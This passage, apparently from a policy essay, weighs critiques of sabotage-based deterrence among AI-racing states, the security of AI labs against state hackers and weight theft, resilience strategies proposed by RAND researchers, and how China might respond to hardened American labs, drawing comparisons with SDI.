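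Many critics doubt that threats of sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and no single step clearly calls for an attack. A government might not know how far its rival had got, and a damaged project could recover. China would also have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation, which the United States suggested in 2018 might follow a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* also finds that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

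Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a country that stopped its own programme would lose about as much as one whose programme a rival had wrecked, so a threatened country might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still be useful, because the country would have to spend money on protection instead of research. This is a cost-exchange argument like the ones about SDI, but Hendrycks and Khoja don't estimate what the threat or the protection would cost.

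Leaving labs exposed also has dangers. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, considers it very likely that Chinese intelligence services are already targeting American labs. "Superintelligence Strategy" itself recommends that governments keep the most powerful models' weights away from rogue actors. In principle a lab could stop at level 3 and leave itself open to the best state hackers, but it could not choose which states got in, so a lab that stayed open to China for the sake of stability would also be open to Russia.

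Some RAND researchers would rely less on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry more resilient, an idea taken from the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience has an advantage over secrecy because spare data centres and backup power make sabotage less rewarding without stopping a rival from following with its own research. However, they do little against theft, and every extra copy of a model's weights gives a thief another place to steal them from.

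China seems more likely to respond with a crash programme than with sabotage. It is already building up its chip industry, and spending more on it would help domestic companies and wouldn't require attacking a nuclear power. *Against racing to AGI* warns that one country's racing can convince the other that it must race too. A shortage of chips would limit how fast China could go, at least until its factories caught up.

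The Soviet Union lost interest in its most ambitious projects to match SDI once talks offered something better. If China reacts the same way, its response to hardened labs will depend heavily on whether it is still negotiating with the United States when the labs tighten security.
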